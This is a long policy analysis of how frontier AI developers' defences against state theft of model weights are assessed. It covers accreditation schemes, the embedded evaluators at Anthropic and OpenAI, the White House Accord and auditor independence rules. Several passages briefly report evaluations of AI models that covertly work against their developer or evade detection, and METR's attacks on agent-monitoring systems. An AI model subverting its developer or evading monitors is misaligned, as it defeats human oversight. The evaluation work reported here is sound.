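Nobody was defending the network, which is the most important omission for judging state attackers. Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind should include active defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

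Earlier tests suggest that models have improved less at evading detection than at attacking. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the private evaluator Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

The range also had no hardware to tamper with or employees to bribe, so people would still have to examine a developer's buildings, supplies and staff. Because a password is tiny, the models never had to move terabytes of weights past a limit on outgoing data.

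AI is less proven as a judge of detection. In April 2026 Simbian, a security vendor, tested 11 models on finding evidence of attacks in realistic records. Security Today (2026) reports that the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence for each type of attacker behaviour. Simbian designed the test itself, and newer models may do better. AISI has also used AI agents to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. The agents found some, but methods that involved more human work gave clearer and more useful results. This favours giving AI tools to the few qualified assessors rather than replacing the assessors with AI.

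There is also a conflict of interest, because the models that solved Zero Energy come from OpenAI, one of the companies that needs assessing. AISI tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models have, so an assessor who wanted the same abilities would need OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company rates the model's hacking ability, but a client would want someone outside the company to confirm that the model attacks OpenAI's systems as hard as it attacks others. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse to let an assessor map its network with a model running on a rival's servers.

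An assessor could avoid both problems by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, but it would be a weaker attacker. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking at the time of its tests, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. Until then, assessors should treat a clean result from an open model as cautiously as one from a mediocre red team.

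## What accreditation schemes test

Clients who can't judge an assessor's skill usually look for accreditation, which is an outside body's formal recognition that an assessor meets set standards. None of the schemes described here was designed for frontier developers. The closest ones cover British government systems, European banks, and American defence contractors and cloud services.

Accreditation schemes certify either firms or individuals, and clients can easily confuse the two kinds of credential. A firm's credential mostly shows that it has sound procedures and employs some suitable staff. An individual's credential shows that they passed an exam or an interview. Neither kind guarantees that the person who passed will do the client's work.

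A client should look the firm up in the scheme's register, get the assessors' names, confirm their certificates with the issuers, and name the assessors in the contract. For CBEST, a scheme for testing British financial firms, the register is on the website of CREST, a membership body for security companies. CREST also confirms individuals' credentials by email, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*.

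### Penetration testers: CHECK and CREST

Britain's NCSC uses the CHECK scheme to approve firms to test government systems and critical infrastructure. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires a team leader to hold a Principal title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. Other testers need the lower Practitioner title. They must also keep a technical certificate up to date, according to CREST. Everyone needs at least SC clearance, one step below the vetting for regular access to top-secret material. The Cyber Scheme, a British examining body, says a firm applying to join submits two recent test reports by its proposed leader.

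To keep CHECK status, firms must also regularly carry out CHECK tests and give every tester a suitable training plan, which for team leaders may include at least two NCSC events a year. Every contract must allow the firm to give the NCSC a copy of its report. Cradduck (2025) writes in *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* that the NCSC reviews these reports. These reviews are better evidence of quality than an exam passed years ago, because someone competent reads the actual work.

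The work is fairly basic. The NCSC requires testers to look for "all obvious potential vulnerabilities" within the agreed scope. On a network, they list the devices, find out which services are running, look for weaknesses, exploit them and see how far they can get. The testers and the client stay in touch throughout so that both know which tests are under way. The tests are therefore a poor way to learn whether the client would notice a spy, although they are a good way to find faults.

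CREST works on a larger scale, and reports 500 member firms and 6,000 certifications awarded. One person can hold several certifications, so the 6,000 is not a headcount. Some member firms also do quite different work, such as responding to incidents. Applicants submit their policies and procedures, CREST checks that they have indemnity insurance, and members go through a lighter review each year.

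A firm can be a member of CREST without employing anyone who has passed a CREST exam. According to *Our Accreditation Standards*, CREST considers employees' skills, experience and any qualifications they hold. Exam candidates are advised, but not required, to have 2,500 hours of experience for the lowest level and 10,000 for the highest, according to the security vendor Cobalt.

### Threat-led testers: CBEST, TIBER-EU and DORA

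In a threat-led penetration test, the testers imitate attackers whom intelligence analysts consider likely to target the organisation. The Bank of England has run a scheme of such tests, CBEST, since 2014. An intelligence firm studies the likely attackers, and a separate testing firm carries out the attack. The Bank accredits both firms, which must also belong to CREST.

The intelligence firm needs a certified threat intelligence manager. The testing firm needs a certified manager, whose exam covers running tests safely as well as technique, and a certified specialist with long experience of simulated attacks. These people sign off all the major work. According to Cobalt, CREST has since renamed the two attack certificates Certified Red Team Manager and Certified Red Team Specialist, so a CV may show the old or new names.

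Pen Test Partners' *CBEST Red Teaming* puts the experience required of both at 14,000 hours of penetration testing, including 4,000 at financial institutions. These figures come from a firm that sells the tests, not from the Bank of England. If they are right, a certificate holder has the equivalent of about eight years of full-time experience, but a good part of it is specific to banks.

The Bank expects financial firms and their testing providers to report each other's misconduct. A firm must tell CREST if a provider tries to manipulate the test, and must tell the regulator if it suspects that underqualified people are doing the work. Providers must tell the regulator if the firm excludes weak systems, warns its security staff about the test or presses for a more favourable report. An AI scheme could copy this arrangement almost unchanged.

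TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's equivalent, requires approval of providers for each test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on procurement requires an intelligence firm to supply at least three references from earlier work. The financial authority's test manager then checks both this firm and the testing firm, and the client may not sign a contract if either falls short. The superseded 2018 guidelines, in the section *Red team providers*, required testing firms to have five references and insurance. They also called for a mix of skills that included exploit development, physical break-ins and social engineering (tricking people), which matches RAND's list of attack methods much better than CHECK's minimum tests do.

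TIBER-EU is not law, and for mandatory tests the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) and a detailed regulation under it take precedence, as DeepStrike's *TIBER-EU Framework Explained* points out. Article 27 of DORA requires testers to have a strong reputation, relevant expertise, an independent report on how they manage the risks of testing, and indemnity insurance. They must also either hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct, so they can satisfy the law without passing an exam.

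### Auditors of controls: CMMC and FedRAMP

Two American programmes accredit people to check whether an organisation has the controls it claims. CMMC, the Pentagon's certification programme for its contractors, has three levels. At Level 2, private assessors check compliance with NIST SP 800-171, which also appears in RAND's benchmark for SL3. The Cyber AB authorises the assessment firms after the Pentagon's own assessors have examined each firm's security. An individual assessor must have three years' experience in cybersecurity and one in auditing, and must pass an exam and a background check.

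CMMC Level 3 adds requirements meant to protect against advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for patient, well-resourced attackers, many of them states. At this level, the Pentagon's own staff carry out the assessments instead of private assessors.

FedRAMP is the US government's approval programme for cloud services. A2LA, a private accreditation body, has traditionally vetted FedRAMP's assessors against an international standard for inspection bodies. These assessors are a natural choice for checking a developer's cloud environment, and their work can include penetration tests. However, their credential doesn't show that they understand how an intelligence service would attack one.

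| Credential | Who decides | What a client can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHECK team leader | NCSC | Finds and exploits ordinary weaknesses, and has clearance | Whether they could get in unnoticed |
| CREST membership | CREST | The firm has procedures, insurance and suitable staff | Who will do the work |
| CBEST accreditation | Bank of England | Can imitate known attackers safely on live systems | Skill with hardware, buildings and recruitment |
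| TIBER-EU approval | The authority's test manager | The team suited one particular test | Whether it suits a different target |
| CMMC Level 2 assessor | The Cyber AB | Can check one standard item by item | Whether the controls would stop a state |
| FedRAMP assessor | A2LA and FedRAMP | Can check a cloud service's controls | Whether the controls would stop a state |

### One threat-led test from start to finish

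CBEST is an example of the testing a client could request at a developer. The Bank of England's indicative schedule is 6 weeks for setup, 10 for threat intelligence, 14 for testing and 4 for closing. The total is 34 weeks, but the average project takes 9 to 12 months.

1. **Setting up.** The regulator writes to the firm and names the services to test. A small control group inside the firm proposes the systems behind them and agrees with the regulator what the testers should try to achieve. At a developer, that might be to copy the newest model's weights out of the training cluster. Nobody outside the control group may know about the test, and the project gets a code name. The firm then hires its two accredited providers.

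2. **Intelligence.** The intelligence firm first studies the target as an attacker would, avoiding contact that might raise an alarm. It then reports on who might attack and how, and writes scenarios. The testing firm turns these into a draft plan. At a three-hour workshop, the regulator comments on the intelligence reports and hears the plan.

3. **Attack.** The testers attack live systems and usually report progress every week. If they are slow to get through one stage, the control group can give them a "leg up", such as the access they would have gained there, so that they have time to test the next. The regulator must agree to this, and the report must mention it.

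4. **Closing review.** The testers interview the security staff, who by now know about the test, and assess how well they detected and responded to the attack. They also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and money. The firm writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator follows it for 6 to 12 months or longer. There is no pass or fail.

The testers' opinion on what a better-resourced attacker could have done is both the part most relevant to state attackers and the part that depends most on knowledge the certificates don't test.

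### Known groups and unknown methods

The Bank of England wants CBEST scenarios to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible" and to draw on real attacks. Its *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) reports that highly capable state actors were among the attackers that testers imitated most often that year.

Imitating state attackers is a fair test of defences against much of what they do. Volt Typhoon, a group that Western governments link to China, relies on valid passwords and on tools already present in the victim's network. A good commercial team can copy both methods. But the published record of a group's attacks is a biased sample, because many top-level state attacks stay secret.

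Nobody can write a test scenario around an attack method they don't know about. A leg-up partly solves this problem, but somebody has to think of what access to give. A client will readily hand over an engineer's account, but is much less likely to offer control of an altered chip underneath its monitoring software. Nobody will ask for that access if nobody involved has ever seen such a chip.

Testers also can't use some known attack methods. The Bank of England lists physical attacks among those that may fall outside a CBEST test, and notes that law and ethics rule out others. Testers must always consider malicious insiders, but they simulate one with an account that has agreed access. The Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends insider scenarios because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner. These scenarios show what a recruited engineer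 could steal, but they don't test how easily a foreign service could recruit one.

### Whether accreditation predicts quality

The best evidence on accreditation would come from sending accredited and unaccredited teams against the same systems. The Bank's published lessons don't include that comparison, but they do show what accredited teams find. In 13 tests in 2025, the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Testers exploited unpatched machines, weak passwords, credentials kept in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. The 2024 report also described continued gaps in basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024).

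These results are good evidence that accredited teams can get far inside large financial firms, but weak evidence of how they would do against harder targets, because a team that finds a password in a spreadsheet doesn't need to show what else it can do. A developer that is really at SL3 should have fixed most of these faults, so an assessor's successes against banks may be a poor guide to its chances against such a developer.

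The same report gives a reason to prefer attacks to questionnaires. The firms scored their own threat-intelligence work above target in all four areas. The providers are supposed to challenge such scores, and the scores cover a different subject from the break-ins. Still, a client who saw only the scores would have had a much more favourable view of the firms than one who also saw the results of the break-ins.

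The regulators strongly encourage firms to use a different accredited provider for each CBEST, and say they will question firms that don't. One reason they give is that providers use different methods. Accreditation therefore sets a minimum, and clients still need to choose carefully and to change assessors.

Demand can also attract weak firms. In *Choosing a DORA TLPT provider*, Sahib writes that many firms that had never run a threat-led test under TIBER-EU or CBEST began advertising such tests after DORA took effect in January 2025. He adds that some have the right accreditations but not the right people. Sahib leads red teams, so he has a reason to disparage newcomers, but a client can check his claim by asking a firm for names and references.

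A good result also goes out of date. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants firms to combine them with automated checks. This limitation matters more for AI developers, whose systems change with each generation of chips.

### What a scheme for SL4 and SL5 would have to examine

None of these schemes certifies that someone can judge defences at SL4 or SL5. CBEST comes closest, but its 14 weeks of testing by a commercial team resemble an OC3 operation more than an OC4 one.

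Governments and researchers have tended to leave it to the state to assess whether organisations can resist state attackers. The Pentagon uses government assessors at CMMC Level 3. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes to outline options for AI. Only the option with legally binding standards explicitly aims to protect against states, and it relies on government penetration tests as well as audits. The two less demanding options, federal procurement rules and industry certification, use third-party assessors.

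A scheme for private assessors at these levels would need a practical exam. Examiners could build replicas of a developer's systems and plant a different route to the weights in each, such as an altered device, a compromised supplier or an employee under pressure. Suppose a team must find the route in at least four of five exercises, and its results are independent. A team with a 90% chance of finding each route would pass about 92% of the time, and one with a 20% chance would pass less than 1% of the time. A team with a 60% chance would pass about a third of the time, so the exam would exclude the weakest teams more reliably than it would identify the best.

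Testing candidates on replicas would also be expensive. AISI spent five months preparing the Zero Energy range, and at that pace a single team would need about two years to build five. The replicas would need the buildings, hardware and staff that Zero Energy lacked. Because candidates could tell others what they had seen, examiners would have to keep replacing the exercises.

An exam for assessors would have to test more than the ability to attack. Candidates would also have to read a developer's designs and vetting files, identify which routes of attack remain open, and admit what they can't judge. To test knowledge of methods that only intelligence agencies know, the examiners would need clearances and might have to keep the questions secret. Clients would then have to trust the examiners much as they now have to trust the assessors.

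#### Accrediting now or waiting

The case for accrediting assessors soon is that clients will appoint them anyway. California, for example, has to decide whom to designate as auditors whether or not a good exam exists. Without a scheme, a firm whose staff include a few people with impressive CVs can call itself an expert in state attackers, and nobody can disqualify it. A register would at least provide named individuals, a complaints procedure and insurance. It could start small and improve, as CBEST has. For CBEST, the financial regulators reviewed CREST's existing process and added requirements for their sector, and an AI authority could do the same.

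The case against a new scheme is that, if built quickly, it would test what examiners already know how to test, which is breaking into networks. Almost half of RAND's attack methods involve buildings, supplies, eavesdropping or people. A certificate that required thousands of hours of penetration testing would exclude the hardware and counterintelligence specialists whom developers' clients most need. For those attack methods, it would be worse than no certificate, because clients would stop asking who had examined the defences against them. Experts also still disagree about basic questions, such as whether shielded rooms are worth the money, and an early syllabus might adopt the views of whoever wrote it.

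The case against accreditation is stronger for a general title such as "SL4 assessor" than for narrower credentials. An authority could soon accredit software penetration testers, since CHECK and CBEST provide most of the method. It could then add hardware, physical security and insider recruitment as it finds examiners for each. Each certificate should name the methods it covers and expire after two or three years. Until every specialism has examiners, a client that wants an SL4 verdict will have to assemble its own team and ask a government agency to judge what the team can't.

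## Whom the developers have appointed so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company and use its systems for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Anthropic has since named three organisations and OpenAI four, with METR on both lists. None of the announced remits covers theft of model weights by a state.

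### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. A security assessor could probably manage without the architecture, but would also need network plans, vetting files and entry to the data centres, none of which may be available to a risk-assessment team.

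METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions in the upper two tiers, but the evaluators may dispute them publicly as long as they don't reveal the redacted information.

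SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Since the report's publication, METR has reviewed the parts on misaligned models and automated research.

The third organisation is Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Its planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Because the other two tasks concern models, "adversarial testing" more likely means attempts to make a model misbehave than attacks on Anthropic's network.

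### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four firms can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about subversion, meaning a model that covertly works against its developer: that training didn't encourage it, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information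 from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This restriction on using conversations would seriously hamper an assessment of insider threats, where much of the evidence comes from interviews.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR had proposed. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about the scope. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

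Thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised, because the assessors have no access to Slack, the company's messaging system, and can speak only to certain people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may hold a grudge, but the published agreements do have short terms and narrow scopes.

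The last column of the table is an interpretation of the announced work. Individual employees may know more about intrusion than their organisation's remit suggests.

| Assessor | Developer | Remit | Competence relevant to theft by a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Has found flaws in the monitoring of AI agents |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | None evident |
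| Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Unclear until Anthropic defines the testing |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Covert misbehaviour by models, and whether safeguards detect it | Judging whether monitors notice concealed activity |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Has found flaws in the monitoring of AI agents |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | None evident |
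| Goodfire | OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | None evident |

### Who controls the findings

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic's position had apparently softened by 8 October, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the Indian Express article that carries the Reuters report.

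Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it seeks only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

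Earlier terms were stricter. METR (2026) noted in its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though the researchers said the main conclusions survived. But METR publicly rejected part of Anthropic's February risk report, so unfavourable findings do get out, though it is harder to know how many don't.

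Redactions are easier to justify in assessments of protection against theft than in assessments of model behaviour, because a published weakness could help an attacker. A sensible compromise would be for developers to publish the assessor's name, scope, methods and overall verdict, and to give the full report to the board and, where appropriate, the government.

Reuters says two measures to protect trade secrets were under discussion, but both would work poorly for security assessment. The first would have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work. In a red-team test, any observers would have to come from the small control group that knows about the test, as in CBEST. The second would stop people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. With perhaps 150 qualified people available, this would worsen the shortage.

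### Whether anyone is checking for theft

Of the evaluators developers have appointed so far, METR has come closest to testing whether they can resist state attackers. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had earlier in the year at Anthropic. Such flaws could help an intruder steal model weights if the intruder can hijack an agent that has access to them, but that is only one of many ways to steal weights.

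Anthropic's policy would allow a proper security review. The company aims to have credible outside parties review its risk reports, and the August report has an appendix on security. Anthropic could give an unredacted copy of that appendix to people with experience of state intrusions, as it gave the biology chapter to SecureBio.

Anthropic lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate among its voluntary commitments, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, and the certificate doesn't show that a spy would fail to reach the model weights. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about evaluating models' capabilities and safeguards, not a developer's defences against state attackers.

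The assessors who gave the December grade remain unnamed. In May 2024 RAND listed outside red-teaming among several measures that were not yet widespread but that developers could adopt within a year. A company that has followed this advice could name the firm it hired, the dates of the tests and the systems attacked without revealing the findings. These details would help a client much more than a general assurance that security is a priority.

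### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

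According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The auditor then assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

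"Cybersecurity" here refers to what a model might do to other people's computers. The four commitments don't mention protecting weights or keeping intruders out of the company. One could reasonably argue for a wider audit, because a stolen model escapes all these controls and an auditor must therefore consider theft to say whether they work. But the wording doesn't oblige a company to accept that argument.

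On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and announce a process for internal controls on model alignment.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for these controls. It will also aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee to review its compliance with the accord.

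These dates also concern the models' conduct. OpenAI says its four pilots support its commitments under the accord, so it may be able to meet the December deadline without hiring anyone to examine its defences against spies. A board or insurer that hears in January that a developer "has an external auditor" should ask to see the auditor's terms of reference.

The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so results from different companies may not be comparable. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and could add the protection of model weights to them, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

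### How much confidence an audit can give

A more ambitious proposal does include theft. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make information security one of four categories of risk that auditors should cover, alongside misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms. They want audits of whole companies, because a developer can have a well-protected public service while its training systems and stored weights are comparatively exposed. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

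- AAL-1 takes a few weeks to a few months and costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test a system mostly from outside and rely heavily on the company's statements, so they can't detect deliberate concealment.
- AAL-2 takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors read internal documents, interview staff in several departments and can find basic failures of security controls. They still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.
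- AAL-3 lasts several years. Auditors may examine any system or decision, and check all important aspects of the security arrangements directly. Their payment must come from someone other than the company.
- AAL-4 is continuous and is meant to catch even determined deception. It includes surprise inspections of buildings and destructive tests on samples of hardware, and probably requires government involvement.

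The last two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, could each cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 possible in late 2027.

An assurance level describes how far to trust an audit, whereas RAND's security level describes how strong the defences are, so an excellent AAL-3 audit could conclude that a developer has only reached SL2. AAL-3 has a limitation that matters for state attackers. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors at this level can't detect a compromised hardware supply chain, which is one of the routes of attack that SL5 is supposed to block. A board that trusts its own staff could use AAL-4's hardware tests without all of its protection against deception, but an outside client might need both.

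The current arrangements fit these levels only roughly. METR's access at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 for model behaviour but falls short of AAL-3 because some information is off limits. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since the team sees a lot but examines only four claims. METR's study of one training run is similarly detailed but limited in scope. SecureBio's and Transluce's reviews are closer to AAL-1, while Goodfire's work is more like technical help than an audit. None of these arrangements has a level for theft by a state, because none is designed to assess it. Too little is known about the assessments behind the December grade to assign them a level.

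These placements are judgements, and the scale itself has interested contributors. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped to write or review the paper.

### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He also says he has seen small audits of large organisations produce real findings in some areas and "sampling error dressed up as assurance" in others. His comments appear in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess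 AI risks*.

In the same article, John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, calls the access exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for and notes that companies rarely grant it voluntarily. That is a good reason to welcome the team, but it doesn't address Krell's point about numbers. A better answer to Krell is that six people can do useful work on a narrow question, as Apollo's six may on their four claims.

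How much the size of the team matters depends on what it is looking for. Suppose 200 systems give access to the weights, and six people have time to examine 40 of them, chosen at random. If five systems have a serious flaw, the team has about a 68% chance of examining at least one. If only one does, the chance is 20%. A small team will therefore probably notice general carelessness but miss a single open route, which may be all a spy needs. The team could improve its odds by choosing the systems well, but only if someone on it knows where an intelligence service would look.

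Six people would be just enough to assess theft with one specialist of each kind, from software intrusion to the recruitment of insiders, and nobody to check anyone else's work. RAND's yardstick for even an OC3 operation is a larger team. Krell wants Anthropic to add embedded staff as its models become more capable. If they are to judge resistance to a state, the new staff should come from different professions from those of the six already there.

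## Independence rules from financial auditing applied to security assessors

A skilled assessor is of little use to a client if the assessor has a reason to be lenient with the developer. Accountants who audit public companies have such a reason, because the companies they audit pay them. US law has had detailed rules on this conflict of interest since 2002. The rules don't apply to security assessors, but a client can write similar ones into a contract.

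### The American rules and the failures behind them

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited both. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, so Andersen would have risked losing both if it had refused to approve the accounts.

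Section 201 of the Act therefore bans a firm from selling certain services to a company while auditing it. It names eight groups, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, internal audit and management functions. Other services, such as tax advice, are legal if the audit committee of the company's board approves them in advance. Section 301 makes that committee, rather than the managers, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor.

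Long acquaintance can also make auditors lenient. Under section 203, the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must hand over to colleagues after five years, although the firm can keep the client. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen about a decade before the collapse, so a one-year wait would not have stopped him.

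The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, has a broader test in its Rule 2-01. An auditor isn't independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The SEC considers whether a service or relationship gives auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, requires auditors to check their own work, or makes them act as managers or advocates for the client. The rule also bars auditors from owning the client's shares, going into business with it, and accepting fees that depend on the result.

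The SEC overhauled this rule in 2000, when audit firms were earning increasing amounts from consulting. That January, an investigation the SEC had ordered at PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on staff investments. A client therefore shouldn't rely on an assessor's own declaration of independence.

Before 2002 the large audit firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review that came out a month after Enron's bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this system with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and read the working papers of selected audits. In 2023 they found that about 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. They select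 many audits that look risky, so the figure overstates how often audits fail. Still, the rate is high for a profession with exams, licences and two decades of inspections.

### A security firm that also sells other services

The table applies the SEC's principles to a firm that assesses a developer's defences and also sells the developer something else. The proposed rules are an interpretation, because the SEC's rule doesn't cover security assessments.

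| Other service | Conflict | Rule a client could set |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the network | The firm would judge whether its own staff notice intruders | Ban it during the assessment and for a year before |
| Incident response | The firm may have declared that an intruder was gone | Let another firm judge whether the clean-up worked |
| Red-team tests | A new finding may show that the firm missed something last year | Allow them if the board commissions them and sees every report |
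| Model evaluations | The firm has more income and access to lose | Allow them, but count the fees towards a limit |
| Designing repairs | The firm would later judge its own design | Let the firm describe the flaw, but not design the repair |

Financial auditing's bans on owning shares in the client, accepting fees that depend on the result and checking one's own work can apply to security assessors almost unchanged. So can the rule that a board committee hires the auditor, because a head of security who chose the assessor would be choosing who examines their own work.

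Section 206's one-year wait needs changing for security assessors. It disqualifies the whole firm from auditing the client, which is too harsh where few firms are qualified, and it doesn't cover people who move from a developer to an assessor. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, they suggest that a developer's recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow task, under a lead auditor without such ties. They also want lead auditors not to hold shares directly in the developer, which is difficult for former employees of a private company, who often can't sell their shares quickly.

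Limits on income from one client would also need to change. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one. For example, a firm that worked only for the six companies in the White House Accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its income from each client, which exceeds both limits. It would need seven equal clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit.

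Some stricter rules could leave few or no eligible assessors. A ban on anyone who had ever worked at a frontier developer would have excluded 18 of the 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study. Requiring developers to change firms regularly could also leave them without an assessor. If only three firms were competent, and each had to leave after two years and stay away for five, the developer would have no assessor in the seventh year.

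### Evidence on rotation and banned services

The evidence for changing auditors is weak. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied PCAOB data on American audits in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*. They found no evidence that audit quality fell the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little evidence that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

Italy has long required companies to change audit firms periodically. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* that new firms worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year, yet the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. A new security assessor would also have to learn the developer's systems first, and those systems may change within three years.

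Researchers disagree about the ban on other services. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more of these services from their auditors. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between such fees and whether auditors warned that a struggling company might fail. Neither study was an experiment, and companies that buy more of these services may also differ in other ways.

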